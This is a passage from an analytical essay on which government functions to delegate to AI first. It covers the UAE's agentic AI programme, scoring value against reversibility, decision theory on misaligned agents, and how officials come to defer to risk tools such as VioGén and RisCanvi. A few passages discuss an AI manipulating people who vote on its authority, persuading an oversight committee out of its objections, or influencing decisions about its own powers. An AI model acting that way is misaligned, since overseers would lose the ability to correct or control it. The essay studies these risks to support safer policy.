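The study is strong evidence that judges predicted poorly, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the algorithm, because it simulated a court that followed every recommendation. Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm did not account for, such as keeping a parent with her children. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several such aims and found that the gains held for violent crime and did not require larger racial disparities, but they could not test every aim a judge might have. A court could delegate only the prediction and leave the decision to the judge, but the gain would then depend on whether the judge knew when to follow the prediction.

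### Decisions that people cannot make in time

Some decisions lose their value within minutes. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) imagines the US cybersecurity agency using AI to test continuously for weaknesses and the financial regulator using it to scan for early signs of market manipulation. A government that ranked functions by how much they benefit from speed would start with work like this, even if few people did it and their decisions were already sound.

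Suppose an intruder takes over an official's account and copies 1,000 records a minute. If an on-call engineer needs 30 minutes to respond, the intruder will have copied 30,000 records by then. Software that locks the account within six seconds limits the loss to 100. Most of that advantage disappears if an engineer has to approve the lock, so the department has to let the system act first and report afterwards. In a benefits office, by contrast, AI can save time on a claim even if an official still approves the outcome.

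Locking an account is easy to undo, and a false alarm may take up an hour of an official's time. A missile strike cannot be undone, and Vaintrob warns that automated processes in military response could escalate a conflict. Departments should also check whether the final decision has to be fast. Software can put a day's hold on a suspicious bank transfer within seconds, which captures most of the value of speed and gives a person time to make the harder decision of whether to cancel it.

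### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in announcing a large programme based on the value of AI. In April 2026 its prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid, set a target of moving 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", with lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. The government promised to introduce the systems in phases and to use assessments of their performance and impact to prepare a wider rollout. It also said it would judge ministers and directors general partly on their speed, which gives ministers a reason to convert whatever is quickest to convert, regardless of its value or how easily they could reverse the change.

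In May the UAE Cabinet approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These four categories are too broad to show much about the order of delegation. According to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry or federal body forms a team, led by its own head, to set targets and choose the indicators for judging them. The Cabinet also launched training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits.

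The first four agents followed later that month, and the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes their work:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and streamlines the search for suppliers.
- The tax auditing agent helps verify data and review returns.
- The customer service agent, officially the "Customer Happiness AI Agent", finds information for staff who answer the public.
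- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

This was a more cautious start than the April announcement implied. The agents mostly assist staff, and only tax auditing comes close to decisions about particular people or companies. The launch announcement credits the agents with faster and better work but includes no measurements of either. It reports that ADNOC, the state oil company, had more than 115 AI agents in its corporate services and 80% utilisation of agentic AI over 90 days. Those figures show that employees used the systems, but not how much time the agents saved or how many mistakes they made.

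*Human-centric AI*, published by The Week, says that agents may carry out and coordinate work with greater autonomy, while officials set priorities and exercise judgement over consequential matters. The UAE Government (2026) says that AI systems will "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", with human support when needed. The two descriptions are compatible if agents make only minor decisions, but governments and the people affected may disagree about which decisions are minor, since a tax penalty that is minor to the treasury could close a small shop.

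The programme soon expanded beyond routine services. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reported that more than 100 federal officials attended the August launch of a strategic track covering policy, foresight and government performance, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) described the September launch of an AI adviser to the Cabinet. The country is also pursuing AI-assisted lawmaking. Oversight tools have appeared as well, including an "agent control tower" for following AI decisions, covered in Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

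On 25 November the Cabinet approved a government-wide strategy for agentic AI and FedAI, a shared national platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. Two days later the government named FedAI's first 17 partner companies and organisations. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) reported that a personal assistant called Mira will let people request federal services in their own words from March 2027, and that the Cabinet has told every federal body to connect its services. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include cutting the time for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%, improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and running at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure.

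Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the government has met these targets unless it defines them more precisely. A department whose decisions are 80% accurate cannot become 90% more accurate. If the aim is to remove 90% of errors, accuracy would rise to 98%, but someone would first have to measure the existing error rate. The 50% target is also unclear, because it could refer to services or transactions. In the Turing Institute's British data, the vehicle tax check accounted for over 60% of all transactions, while the median service handled about 44,000 a year. A government with a similar pattern could convert half of its services without changing most transactions, or convert more than half of its transactions by changing a single service.

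### The cost of delay

At the May retreat, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, argued that governments that fall behind risk a widening gap in capability, according to the Dubai Media Office. Vaintrob makes a similar argument for the United States, with more attention to what could go wrong, and cites evidence from early 2025, including that private-sector job listings were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. Within government, the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. If AI progress accelerates, an agency that stays exactly two years behind will still face a growing gap in capability.

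Vaintrob gives three reasons why this gap matters. First, a government without capable AI may be unable to understand or respond to dangers that AI creates, such as a destabilising international race. Second, it may lose power to companies that use AI well and become unable to supervise its own suppliers. The third reason is the most relevant to the order of delegation. Agencies that move slowly now may rush to adopt AI after a crisis or a conspicuous failure, with little time to test systems or train staff. By then the systems will probably be more capable and more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and fewer companies may be selling them.

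This argument changes the value of waiting in the two-year example from the previous section. Waiting for evidence from elsewhere was worth 7, an irreversible commitment 2, and a trial that the agency could stop 8. Suppose there is an even chance that a crisis forces the waiting agency to adopt the system in the second year, before any evidence arrives. If a crisis would make that year worth only 1, the value of waiting falls from 7 to 4. The trial's advantage over waiting grows, but waiting still beats an irreversible commitment unless the chance of a crisis exceeds 83%. If rushed adoption went badly enough to be worth −5, that threshold would be 42%. The danger of a later rush is therefore a good reason to start trials early, but a weaker reason to give AI powers that nobody can take back.

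Vaintrob also advises against rushing adoption everywhere. Hasty adoption could let whoever controls the systems subvert democratic processes, and even steady adoption could make officials less alert to risk. Vaintrob favors measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, repairing government data and making it easier to buy systems that have already been vetted. Vaintrob also proposes preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government in a crisis. Most of this can happen before an agency delegates any consequential decision to AI.

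The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects most powerful actors in charge of AI programmes to make a different mistake by handing over trust too early and decisions too late. The result could be a period with the dangers of powerful AI and few of its benefits, because people would stay in the decision process long after they had stopped adding much except delay. The group isn't confident in this forecast, and says that caution like that of Kokotajlo's charity board might justify such a period.

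The forecast concerns powerful AI developers and governments more than benefits offices, and the group supports it with reasoning, not data. But a benefits department could face a small version of the same problem. It might let an AI assistant alter every claimant's record because setting narrower permissions is tedious, while still requiring an official to click "approve" on each award. The department could reduce the danger by restricting the assistant's access, and could separately gain speed by removing approvals that a test had shown to catch no errors.

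### Errors and checking

All of these arguments for value depend on estimates of benefit, and such estimates often leave out the work that AI creates. The Turing Institute's illustration counts one minute saved per transaction, but nothing for checking the system's output or repairing its mistakes. A fuller estimate would be:

net saving per case = minutes saved − (share of cases checked × minutes per check) − (share of cases with an additional error × minutes to correct it)

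Suppose staff check 5% of cases for ten minutes each, which takes half a minute per case on average. Suppose the system also makes errors that staff would not have made in 0.5% of cases, and each takes an hour to correct. That adds another 0.3 minutes per case. The net saving is then 0.2 minutes per case, so the total saving falls from 1,200 years of work to about 240. If the additional errors occur in 1% of cases, the department loses time overall.

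Checking and errors do not always cancel the benefit. If AI saved ten minutes per case instead of one, the same time spent on checking and errors would leave a saving of 9.2 minutes. If it made fewer errors than staff, the last term would add to the saving. A department cannot know which situation it is in until it measures the error rates of both the AI system and its own staff, and few forecasts of savings start with either measurement.

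The formula also counts only the department's time. If a system wrongly stops a disabled person's benefit, an official may need an hour to restore it, while the claimant spends weeks gathering documents and borrowing money for food. An agency that leaves those weeks out of its estimate will rank benefit decisions too high on its list of functions to delegate to AI.

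## Combining value and reversibility into one order

An agency can rank functions by value and safety together by subtracting the harm that errors cause from the benefit of each decision, counting the claimant's losses as well as the department's. The ranking depends heavily on how many errors the agency finds and corrects, because a reversible mistake does lasting harm if nobody reverses it.

### A scoring rule

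The following rule is an illustration, not an established method:

net value per decision = b − e[qc + (1 − q)L]

The gain from delegating one decision is b. Delegation raises the chance of error by e, which is negative if the AI makes fewer errors than staff would. The agency finds and reverses a share q of the added errors. Each reversed error causes a loss of c, and each error that stands causes a loss of L.

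Here is the rule applied to two invented functions:

| | Permit renewals | Benefit terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Gain per decision (b) | £5 | £40 |
| Added chance of error (e) | 1% | 2% |
| Share of errors reversed (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a reversed error (c) | £50 | £300 |
| Loss from an unreversed error (L) | £500 | £5,000 |
| Gross gain a year | £5m | £8m |
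| Expected harm a year | £0.95m | £10.6m |
| Net value a year | +£4.05m | −£2.6m |

Benefit terminations rank first by gross gain, but permits rank first by net value. The net values also imply that the agency should not delegate terminations at all. The AI makes fewer additional errors in terminations (4,000, against 10,000 for permits), but 2,000 of the termination errors are not reversed, at a cost of £5,000 each.

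If the agency improves its appeals so that it reverses 80% of wrongful terminations instead of 50%, delegating terminations becomes worth £3.04m a year, although the AI is no more accurate. Permits still have the higher total value, but each termination now yields £15.20 and each permit only £4.05. An agency that can supervise only a fixed number of automated decisions would therefore start with terminations. Terminations become worth delegating once the agency reverses about 64% of wrongful terminations, and their total value exceeds that of permits once it reverses more than about 85%.

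Better appeals cost money too. If the improvement costs more than £3.04m a year, the agency does better to leave terminations with its staff.

### How many errors an agency corrects

The share of errors reversed is probably the hardest of these numbers to find. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) shows why, and also provides a legal counterpart to the scoring rule. In 1972 a state agency decided that Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped without an oral hearing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court's majority weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error and the likely value of more safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These correspond roughly to the harm, the error rates and the gain in the scoring rule. The majority ruled against him, partly because such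 decisions usually rest on written medical reports.

The two sides disagreed about how often officials corrected such decisions. Officials reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people went on to appeal. They reversed 12.2% of all denials of benefits, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the first stage of review. None of these figures measures the share of errors that officials corrected. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits and later restores 1,220. If it made only those 1,220 mistakes, it corrected all of them, but if it made 2,440, it corrected half. As with small harms in large numbers, only random checks can show how many mistakes the agency made.

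The speed of correction also matters. A claimant who went as far as a hearing waited more than a year after losing the benefit for a final decision. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. If a correction comes too late to prevent the serious harm, an agency using the scoring rule should therefore count the error as unreversed and record its cost as £5,000 rather than £300.

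### One total score

The simplest way to combine value and reversibility is to rank every function by its net value. Officials have to state their assumptions to do this, so anyone who disagrees with the order can point to the number they dispute. The ranking also includes the benefit of improving appeals, which a ranking by staff time would leave out.

A total score fails when it puts a price on something the government has no right to trade away. Suppose AI handles 100,000 deportation cases, saves £100 on each and causes ten wrongful deportations that nobody reverses. If officials value the loss from each wrongful deportation at £500,000, the £10m saving exceeds the £5m harm and the total favours delegation. Officials could set a higher value, but a large enough saving would outweigh any finite figure. People also have rights about how officials reach a decision, such as the right to hear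 the reasons and answer them, and a low error rate does not satisfy these rights. Even in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court required some form of hearing before a final loss of property, and weighed costs only in deciding what kind of hearing the government owed and when.

Averages can also hide errors that occur together. The score for terminations is based on about 4,000 additional errors arriving steadily through each year. Suppose the system does no worse than staff in nineteen years out of twenty, but in the other year a faulty update wrongly stops 80,000 people's benefits. The average is still 4,000 additional errors a year, but an appeals office built to correct 80% of 4,000 errors can handle only 3,200, which is 4% of the errors in the bad year. Delegation then loses about £11.2m a year on average, instead of gaining £3.04m. A shared fault may be easier to repair than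 thousands of unrelated ones, because the agency can reinstate everybody once it finds the cause, though some people may have lost their homes by then. An agency should therefore calculate the result of a bad year separately and ask whether its staff and claimants could cope.

The rule also covers only the decisions made in one year. It leaves out the quasi-option value of waiting for better evidence and the loss of staff who could take the work back. An agency could add both to the formula, but it would have to guess their values, and the final figure would look more precise than it is.

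### A threshold, then a ranking

Alternatively, an agency can exclude functions that fail a safety test, however much they would save, and rank the rest by value. The test might require that the agency correct at least 80% of errors within a month, that no single error can cause irreparable harm, and that staff can resume the work within a week.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a formal model in which public support for an AI agent has no effect unless the agent also meets a separate safety standard. People affected by the agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it operate. The model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each score 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 scores 36, so the supporters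 win despite giving less in total. Even when the agent meets the safety standard, support cannot raise its computing power above a certified ceiling. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from the scheme because they consider a market unsuitable for such harms.

The model takes the safety ceiling as given, so it does not help decide where to put the threshold, which is the hardest part of the method. Any threshold also treats similar cases very differently. If the agency corrected 79% of wrongful terminations, a threshold of 80% would rule out delegating terminations, even though doing so would be worth £2.85m. Departments in this position have a strong incentive to report the extra percentage point without correcting more errors, much as Canada's deduction for good safeguards can move a system down a risk level.

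A threshold can also exclude AI from functions that people perform badly. A ban on any system whose errors might deprive someone of liberty would rule out the bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested, and leave the judges' errors in place. One remedy is to compare the AI with current practice instead of a fixed standard, although that won't satisfy people who object to how a decision is made as well as to its accuracy.

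Functions that pass the test separately may be unsafe to delegate together. If ten services run on the same model, a single fault could stop permits, benefits and tax refunds in the same week, and there would be too few experienced staff to take over all of them. The threshold therefore has to apply both to each service and to the combined group of services that share a model or supplier.

### Splitting the function

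An agency can often avoid choosing between a valuable function and a safe one by delegating only part of the valuable one. Suppose AI reviews the 200,000 benefit cases but can only continue payments, not stop them. It continues 150,000 and passes the other 50,000 to caseworkers. Each case it settles saves £30. In 2% of those cases, it continues a benefit that a caseworker would have stopped, and the agency overpays by an average of £400 before the next review. The net gain is £22 per case, or £3.3m a year. That is more than the agency would gain by fully delegating terminations with the better appeals system, and no one loses a benefit through an AI decision.

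The split works because a wrong payment loses the department some money, while a wrong termination can leave a family without a home. It would work less well if people learned what the system accepts and tailored false claims to it. Some functions cannot be split this way. In the missile example, assessing the warning is the most important part, and a mistake there could start a war even if a person gives the order. In other functions, the value comes from the risky step. For example, letting AI collect documents for a bail hearing would bring little of the gain that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

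A split can also be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the caseworkers know that the AI declined to continue payment in all 50,000 cases they receive and may take this as a recommendation to stop it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, warns more generally that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the result. The agency could mix some unmarked routine cases into the referrals so that a referral reveals less about what the AI concluded, but this would lose some of the time saved.

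The methods work better together. An agency could first rule out delegations that would violate a right or cause a catastrophe, then split the remaining functions where it can, and finally score the parts, with a separate estimate for a bad year. Scoring last helps because officials will find it harder to insist on a threshold once a minister has seen that a function it rules out would save £8m.

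### Known decisions and unknown ones

All of these methods assume that the agency knows which decisions it is delegating. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) showed that this knowledge greatly affects how much trust delegation requires. The paper considers a person deciding whether to let an AI agent choose for her when she is uncertain about both its beliefs and its values.

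They began with an agent that has the same values as the person but different beliefs. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it if and only if she "totally trusts" it. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every value of *t*, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*.

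A single exception is enough to rule out delegating everything, as an invented example shows. Suppose the head of a fraud unit knows that when a system predicts an investigation will recover at least £1,000, such investigations recover only £800 on average. She should not let the system choose between an investigation and another task that is certain to recover £1,000, because it would pick the investigation whenever its estimate was at least £1,000, and lose £200 on average each time. But if the only other task recovers £300, and the system's lower estimates are accurate, she can safely delegate the choice, because the investigations it overestimates are still the better option.

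If the agent's values may also differ from hers, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. After learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to share its preference between any two actions. The paper's extended version, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), proves this by similar reasoning. If she and the agent would prefer different actions in some situation, one can construct a choice whose results differ only in that situation, and she would expect to lose by delegating that choice.

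The proof assumes that every such combination of actions is available, but a government can make most of them unavailable. If a system can only renew a permit or pass it to an official, there are few ways for its values to cause harm. Its values matter a great deal if it is told to do whatever reduces the backlog, because it might then discourage applications, approve everything or close difficult cases without an answer.

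Even for a known decision, better information may not make up for different values. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before choosing. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would give her an average of about 2.33. But Bob values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a bad box or leaves a good one shut. His choices then give her an average of about 1.92, and she does better to decide for herself. If their values differed slightly less, or Bob's information were slightly better, she could do better to let him decide.

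Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", the range of actions and problems open to it. A system with more reach may find opportunities that officials never had, which can justify delegating to it even if its values are imperfect. It may also encounter worse problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A department that gives its permit system access to the payments database therefore changes the set of decisions it is delegating, even if the system's official task stays the same, so the earlier score no longer applies.

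The results describe ideal reasoners with consistent beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI systems are usually not like this, and argue that delegating every decision to systems whose aims nobody can inspect would be even harder to justify. A ministry can't use the theorems to judge whether a particular system is good enough, but they support authorising AI one function at a time instead of giving it a general mandate. The extended version adds that, as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes a less useful way to learn when to delegate.

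### When the order changes the outcome

The scoring rule gives permits the same value whether the agency delegates them first or tenth. In politics, however, an early transfer of power can change who controls later transfers. In *A Sequential Theory of Decentralization*, Falleti (2005) studied Latin American governments that had moved powers from the national level to regions and towns. She argued that the effect on governors' and mayors' power depended largely on the order of the reforms, whereas most writers had assumed that such reforms always strengthen these officials.

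She divided the reforms into administrative ones, which transfer responsibility for services such as schools; fiscal ones, which transfer money or the power to tax; and political ones, such as letting voters elect mayors whom the national government used to appoint. Presidents prefer to give away responsibilities first, then money, then political authority, while governors and mayors prefer the reverse order. Whichever side prevails in the first round usually gets the reform it prefers, which strengthens its position in the next round.

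An earlier version of the article, *A Sequential Theory of Decentralization and Its Effects* (Falleti 2004), compares four countries and follows two in detail.

| | Colombia | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| First reform | 1986: voters gain the right to elect mayors | 1978: provinces take over national primary schools without extra money |
| Next | 1991: towns receive a growing share of national income | 1988: provinces receive a larger fixed share of taxes |
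| Last | 1993: regions and towns take on more services, with funding | 1994: the city of Buenos Aires gains political autonomy |
| Regional and local share of public spending | Rose from 28% to 40% | Rose from 34% to 41% |
| Average rank for shift in power (1 = least, 4 = most) | 3.125 | 1.5 |

Colombia had more than 200 civic strikes between 1971 and 1985. Most were over poor services such as water and electricity, and they pressured the national government to let voters choose their mayors. In 1988 the first elected mayors formed an association, which lobbied the 1991 constitutional assembly for longer terms and more money, and got both. When the national government transferred responsibility for schools two years later, the regions and towns were strong enough to insist on the funds to run them.

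Argentina's military government began by transferring about 6,500 schools and 65,000 employees to the provinces. The cost equalled a fifth of what the provinces received from the national government, and they got no extra money for it. After democracy returned in 1983, the governors needed money so badly that they put it ahead of political power. President Raúl Alfonsín delayed a new tax agreement until 1988 and meanwhile used discretionary payments to win governors' support. In 1991 the national government transferred another 2,000 schools, again expecting the provinces to pay. By 1994 the provinces were doing more work but had gained little power over the president.

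A government that delegates to AI is in the president's position, and presumably wants to stay in control. Its nearest equivalent to political authority is control over AI itself, which includes choosing systems, testing them, setting their permissions and deciding which functions to delegate next. This work can score well under the rule. For example, an assistant that drafts business cases for new AI systems saves time, and an official can correct a poor draft in minutes. But the drafts also supply the estimates of benefit and error that later delegations will depend on. The government should therefore delegate such work late, even if its score would place it early.

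The comparison is limited because governors wanted power and could organise to get it, while a system that renews permits has no comparable interests. The companies that sell such systems and the officials whose careers depend on them do have interests, so Falleti's mechanism applies more directly to them. A supplier that already runs permits and holds the records is well placed to argue for the contract to run benefits. More capable AI might also influence decisions about its own powers. Chandra and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem in their model to be that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on its authority.

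The evidence for the theory is also fairly thin. The ranking covers only four countries, and Mexico (2.625) and Brazil (2.75) are not far behind Colombia. Argentina may have changed least because its provinces already had elected governors and ran half of the public schools, which left less to transfer. Falleti replies that Brazil started from a similar position and changed more, but one comparison cannot settle the question. *Understanding Institutional Changes Toward Decentralised Governance* (Shin, 2016) tested the theory on Japan and South Korea and found that it did not generalise well. Shin concluded that political ideas mattered as much as interests, and that whether a reform transferred authority or only responsibility mattered more than which of Falleti's types it belonged to. That distinction is useful for AI too, since a department can give a system a lot of work without much authority.

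An early choice also doesn't fix everything that follows. Argentina's governors won their 1988 tax law after the president's party lost ground in an election. According to Penn State University Press, J. Tyler Dickovick argues in a book that some countries returned powers to the centre because their presidents had gained strength by resolving an economic crisis. A government might likewise take functions back from AI after a scandal, if it still had people who could do the work.

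Real reforms seldom follow a planned order. *Sequencing decentralization* describes a six-step plan by Bahl and Martinez-Vazquez, from a national debate to monitoring and correction, but observes that countries tend to move when an opportunity arises, and sometimes move backwards. An agency could prepare for this by tying each step to a condition instead of a date. For example, it might delegate benefit terminations only after random checks had shown for a year that it promptly reversed at least 80% of errors. A minister who wanted to move sooner would have to argue openly for dropping the condition.

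## How advice from AI becomes the decision

Agencies that set a condition for each new delegation often exempt advice, because advice doesn't seem to delegate anything. The law doesn't change, the same official signs the decision, and she can refuse any recommendation. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes an advisory tool under development in Nevada for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool transcribes hearings, summarises the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human reviewer then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

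People can also have less legal protection when a system only advises. European data protection law gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but that right may not apply when a system only informs an official. Catalonia's prisons, for example, use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an inmate would struggle to appeal against the score, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the decision. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, said that the European rule "has a big hole" here. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An advisory system's legal position can therefore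 depend on how much its users defer to it.

### How authority moves

People often begin deferring to an adviser because it is usually right. Suppose an official who reviews unemployment appeals decides 85% of cases correctly on her own, and an AI system decides 95% correctly. Each case has two possible outcomes, and the official and the AI make mistakes independently. In 2,000 cases, they would disagree 370 times, with the AI right in 285 of those cases and the official right in 85. She would make 300 errors if she always followed her own judgment, but only 100 if she always accepted the AI's answer. She therefore has a good reason to defer even when she disagrees, but if she always does, she will correct none of the AI's errors, including those in the 85 cases she would have decided correctly.

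She could do better by overriding the AI only when she has information that it lacks, but to find those cases she has to read the files. If reading a file takes 40 minutes and accepting a recommendation takes two, reading all 2,000 files would take almost 1,270 extra hours. Even if she found 85 errors and introduced none, she would spend about 15 extra hours for each error corrected. A manager with a large backlog will find this hard to justify. Legal experts cited by Shorey also warn that systems meant to speed up decisions can make human reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

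The rules of the office may then make advice harder to reject than to accept. In Poland, caseworkers had to give a reason if they changed the category that software proposed for an unemployed person, but not if they accepted it. An official who accepts advice can also point to it if something goes wrong, whereas one who rejects good advice has to defend a personal judgement. Accepting advice does not always protect the official from blame, however. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, observes that institutions credit a system for its successes but blame people for failing to monitor it when it fails. Officials who expect to be blamed have more reason to check the advice, but they don't have more time to check it.

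The change is larger when the official relies on the AI for the facts as well as the recommendation. New Hampshire has explored using chatbots to question unemployment claimants and their former employers, and to summarize the answers for human reviewers. Suppose a summary records that a claimant lost her job after missing four shifts without notice, but omits her text telling her manager that her son was in hospital, and the system recommends refusing the claim. A careful reviewer checks the recommendation against the summary, finds that it follows, and approves the refusal with more confidence than a careless reviewer would have. Reviewers may also rely on the AI for the law. A Nevada official described that state's tool as "somewhat of a training tool as well", because it can find laws that reviewers did not know about. A reviewer who learned the relevant rule from the system would find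 it hard to notice that it had cited the wrong one.

By this point the official still has formal authority, but most of the real authority has moved to the AI. Nobody announced the change, and each step toward it was reasonable.

The extreme case is the fictional Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which stopped objecting to its AI's decisions after the AI had talked it out of every earlier objection. In Kokotajlo's account, the AI really is wiser than the committee. But the record of approvals would look the same if the AI were only more persuasive, and the members themselves might not be able to tell the difference. In a benefits office, the stakes are lower and the official can at least read the case file.

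### Job centres, police and prisons

Three European systems show how often officials accept advice in practice. All three are simple scoring tools, much older than today's language models.

| System | Period of the figure | How often officials kept the result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres: category of help for unemployed people | 2014–2019 | More than 96% | Academic research |
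| VioGén, Spain: risk of repeated domestic violence | 2014 study; repeated by officials in 2024 | About 95% | A study and officials' statements |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia: risk of reoffending | Around 2021 | "95% of cases, if not more" | One official's statement |

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II were eligible for most training and job subsidies, while those in profile III were eligible for almost none. Software scored answers to 24 questions and proposed a profile, and the caseworker made the final choice. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, sociologists at the University of Warsaw, found that caseworkers corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that the tool was meant only to advise, but that many caseworkers treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used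 the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, or adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

Some caseworkers exercised discretion without overriding the software. In Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), one of them explained how she recorded homelessness, which was not among the listed obstacles to finding work. If employers were turning a man away because he had no address, she selected "too much competition". Her judgement shaped the score through the answer she entered, but an override rate counts such a case as agreement with the software.

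Power also moved to the ministry that designed the scoring. Internal documents show that it set the points so that about 60% of unemployed people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Neither the statute nor the regulation mentioned these proportions. A caseworker who accepted a profile as an assessment of someone's needs was therefore also carrying out a budget decision, probably without knowing it. When an official loses real authority, it may pass to other people, such as those who configure the system, rather than to the AI.

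Working conditions contributed to this result. Caseworkers had many clients and little time to interview each one, often in shared offices without privacy. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professional skill and the technology itself as influences on how well frontline staff oversee software. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, is therefore only part of the explanation. Even without this bias, a caseworker who had ten minutes and had to justify every change would still accept most profiles.

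Police in Spain use VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. In the version used until recently, officers answered 35 questions, and software added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from "negligible" to "extreme". The level determined the protection, which ranged from follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance. Eticas' *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) found that officers could raise the level but not lower it, and cited a 2014 study in which officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure to the New York Times ten years later, in an article that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Because officers could not lower a level, the other 5% were all increases, and the figure does not show how often officers thought the level was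 too high.

The rule errs on the side of protecting women, but it doesn't help when an officer accepts a risk level that is too low. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén, which based its rating only on the answers officers entered, rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours said the police had never interviewed them, and a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end her interview.

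VioGén scores also influenced people outside the police. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but her husband ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because her score was low. The judge and the lawyer could have independently checked the police assessment, but both relied on its result.

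Officers had some reason to trust VioGén, and these cases do not show that they would have done better to ignore it. The New York Times examined official reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment, and 55 of them had one of the two lowest scores, which brought the least protection. But 83% of active cases in 2024 also had low scores. The other 17% accounted for about 44% of the killings, a rate roughly four times that of the low-scoring cases. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years, and it probably understates the value of the score, since police gave more protection to women with higher scores.

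Spain's Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. That fall could have other causes, and Juanjo Medina, a University of Seville researcher who has studied the system, says its effectiveness remains unclear. The ministry has refused outside audits, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it dismissed an Eticas investigation because it relied on only 31 interviews. That criticism is fair for general claims about women's experiences, but it does not affect the 95% figure, which came from another source.

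The figure predates the current rules. Police began using a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024 and a new protocol in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The trade union CCOO says the protocol removed the "unappreciated" level, so the lowest rating a woman can now receive is "low".

RisCanvi involves more people than either of the other systems. Psychologists, criminologists and social workers interview each inmate at least every six months and enter risk factors, 10 in the short version and 43 in the full one. The software rates the inmate's risk as low, medium or high, and one of about a hundred "validators" decides whether that rating fits. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the software in at least 95% of cases. According to Euronews (2024), when a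 prisoner applies for parole, the judge receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. The judge may take the validator's agreement as an independent second opinion, although the validator had already seen the software's rating.

### Agreement and accuracy

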